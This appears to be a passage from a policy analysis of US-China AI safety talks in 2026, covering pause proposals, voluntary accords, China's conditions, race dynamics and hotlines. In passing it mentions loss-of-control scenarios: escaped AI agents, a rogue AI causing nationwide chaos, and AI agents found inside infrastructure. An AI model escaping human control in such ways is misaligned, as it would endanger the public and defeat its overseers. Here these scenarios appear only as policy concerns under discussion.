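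Some members of Congress want a pause. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the MAIM proposal and is now Meta's chief AI officer. Wang found it hard to imagine people keeping control of an AI a thousand times more capable than they are. Democrats gained ground in the midterm elections, but a pause would still need the president's signature or enough votes in Congress to override his veto.

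At home, the administration prefers voluntary promises. On 29 September, four days after Xi's visit ended, six AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord gives the government no power to stop a model, and a company that abandoned its commitments would break no law. OpenAI has linked its agreements with outside evaluators to the accord.

### What Beijing wants

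Xi has said publicly that AI must remain under human control. He emphasised this at the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China created to shape AI governance and which competes with Pax Silica, America's partnership on AI supply chains. He repeated it at the White House in September and, according to Xinhua's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in Shenzhen. The other main theme of his launch speech was openness, which most observers took to mean the free models that Chinese companies publish.

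The term "human control" commits China to little until someone defines it. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has observed that Chinese sources define "loss of control" in many ways. China's pre-launch checks mostly concern content, and they exempt models used only inside a company, where a loss of control might begin.

Shortly before the September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV published a post that analysts widely read as setting out China's conditions for an agreement. It asked both countries to separate "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition". It also insisted that the United States prove its rules work on its own companies before asking China to restrict models or disclose risks. The post attacked Anthropic by name and suggested third-party audits of such companies.

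The distinction would let Beijing discuss escaped AI agents or stolen models while refusing to discuss export controls as a safety measure. The distinction is much harder to apply to AI that automates research, because the ability that helps a country win the race also makes the race dangerous. But China has not rejected limits altogether. The Center for American Progress refers to a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of abilities that could cause serious harm, which goes further than anything in the September lists.

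The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has mostly met China's condition about American companies. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. That assessment seems generous, because the audits are more than a year away, the White House accord is voluntary, and the federal testing framework is secret. Beijing could reasonably ask for more, though the same condition would be awkward for Chinese companies.

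After the September visit, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that fairness meant "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", and that in AI the two countries should use their respective strengths "rather than guard against each other", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Both governments have nonetheless taken precautions since then. In October, China drafted export controls on some of its own AI technology. In November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Washington announced tighter restrictions on the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

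### Why a slowdown can look like a freeze

China is about seven months behind the United States in AI. If both countries halved their speed, China would need 14 months to cover the same distance, and if both stopped, it would stay behind for as long as the pause lasted. Equal limits on both countries would therefore preserve the American lead.

MIRI's draft treaty would have a similar effect, although it sets the same FLOP cap for everyone. Existing models could stay in use, and the strongest ones are American, but Chinese developers would not be allowed to train models that match them. Amodei's plan would be worse from Beijing's point of view, because he wants to keep export controls and widen the lead before negotiating the harder limits. A Chinese official could easily conclude that safety was a pretext.

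China has faced this choice before, with nuclear testing. In 1963 it refused to join the Partial Test Ban Treaty, denouncing it as a way for the superpowers to keep their nuclear monopoly, and it tested its first bomb 14 months after the signing. It signed a complete test ban only in 1996, after 45 tests of its own, when it had a working arsenal and less to lose from stopping. If it followed a similar pattern with AI, it would wait until it had enough advanced chips or its models had caught up.

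The country that is behind may still prefer a halt if it expects to fall further behind. The Institute for Progress estimates that the gap would be about 13 months if China could not learn from American models, so a Chinese leader who expected American companies to block distillation should prefer a halt that fixed the gap at seven months. Few Chinese commentators seem to expect China to fall further behind. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted the September talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, and that more American restrictions would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. Trump, meanwhile, believes that America is far ahead. If each government expects to benefit from continuing, neither has much reason to agree to a halt.

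China's fear of an AI accident could outweigh its concern about its rank in AI. The Center for American Progress argues that a rogue AI causing nationwide chaos could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, and that Beijing probably thinks such an AI is more likely to come from a hurried American company than from a Chinese one. If so, China has a selfish reason to want American developers to slow down. It has less reason to slow its own developers, though, and a joint limit would require both countries' developers to slow down.

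### Do hotlines and shared tests lead to limits?

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline on 20 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty less than seven weeks later. The hotline probably did little to produce the treaty, since negotiators had already been discussing a test ban for five years. Limits on long-range missiles took another nine years. Communication channels between Washington and Beijing have a poor record in emergencies. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

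An AI channel could still prevent a serious misunderstanding. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks how either government would convince the other that AI agents found inside its infrastructure were not a deliberate attack. In the earlier example of a government watching for a rival's bid for dominance, only 16 per cent of alarms were real. If an honest rival could clear up four in five false alarms by telephone, that share would rise to 48 per cent. But if a dishonest rival could also talk its way out of half the alarms it caused, the share would fall to 31 per cent and the government would dismiss half the bids it had detected.

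Before the channel can do even this, the two governments must agree on what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked in the same article whether the term would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. Bessent did not say in his 10 November speech whether the channel was operating, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). An agreed definition would be a useful first step towards a shared tripwire, because it would name events that both governments consider dangerous. For it to work as a tripwire, they would also have to agree on what to do after the call.

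Sharing test methods could be more useful for a slowdown, because governments could agree on a threshold more easily if they had tested the same model in the same way. In his speech, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing models before release. But such tests would miss models that companies never release, and the NSA's test is classified. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* adds that no single American institution clearly owns model evaluation, release decisions or diplomacy on AI risk. It describes a similar problem in China, so even talks that both leaders support may be hard to turn into a lasting process.

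Supporters of gradual diplomacy think that easy steps make harder ones possible. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group suggested that quick results on trade can build trust. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wants the United States to show China honestly what it has observed and how it is responding. The Center for American Progress proposes starting with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face break-in.

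Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for him to approve talks, but that an arms-control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* called the trade boards that came out of the May summit "a management device" and not a strategic settlement. The description fits the AI channel too. Bessent said that the understanding on military AI had nothing to do with competition.

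Hotlines and briefings may even have opposite effects. In Roussel and colleagues' model of a level race, mutual restraint becomes possible only once a catastrophe seems about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. A briefing that convinced Chinese leaders that OpenAI had nearly lost control might raise their estimate of this ratio. A hotline that both governments trusted to contain accidents might lower it, for example from 2 to 1.5, and make racing look acceptable again. The talks are therefore more likely to lead to limits if the two sides use them to share evidence of danger, and not only to manage emergencies.

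The two governments have so far focused mostly on emergencies. Before the September talks, Reuters reported that Washington had floated a proposal for American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. That would require less of companies than the pacing many of their own employees have called for. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. The trade truce that supports the whole relationship runs only until 10 January 2027. If it lapsed, the AI dialogue, which rests on a few sentences in two lists, could easily lapse too.
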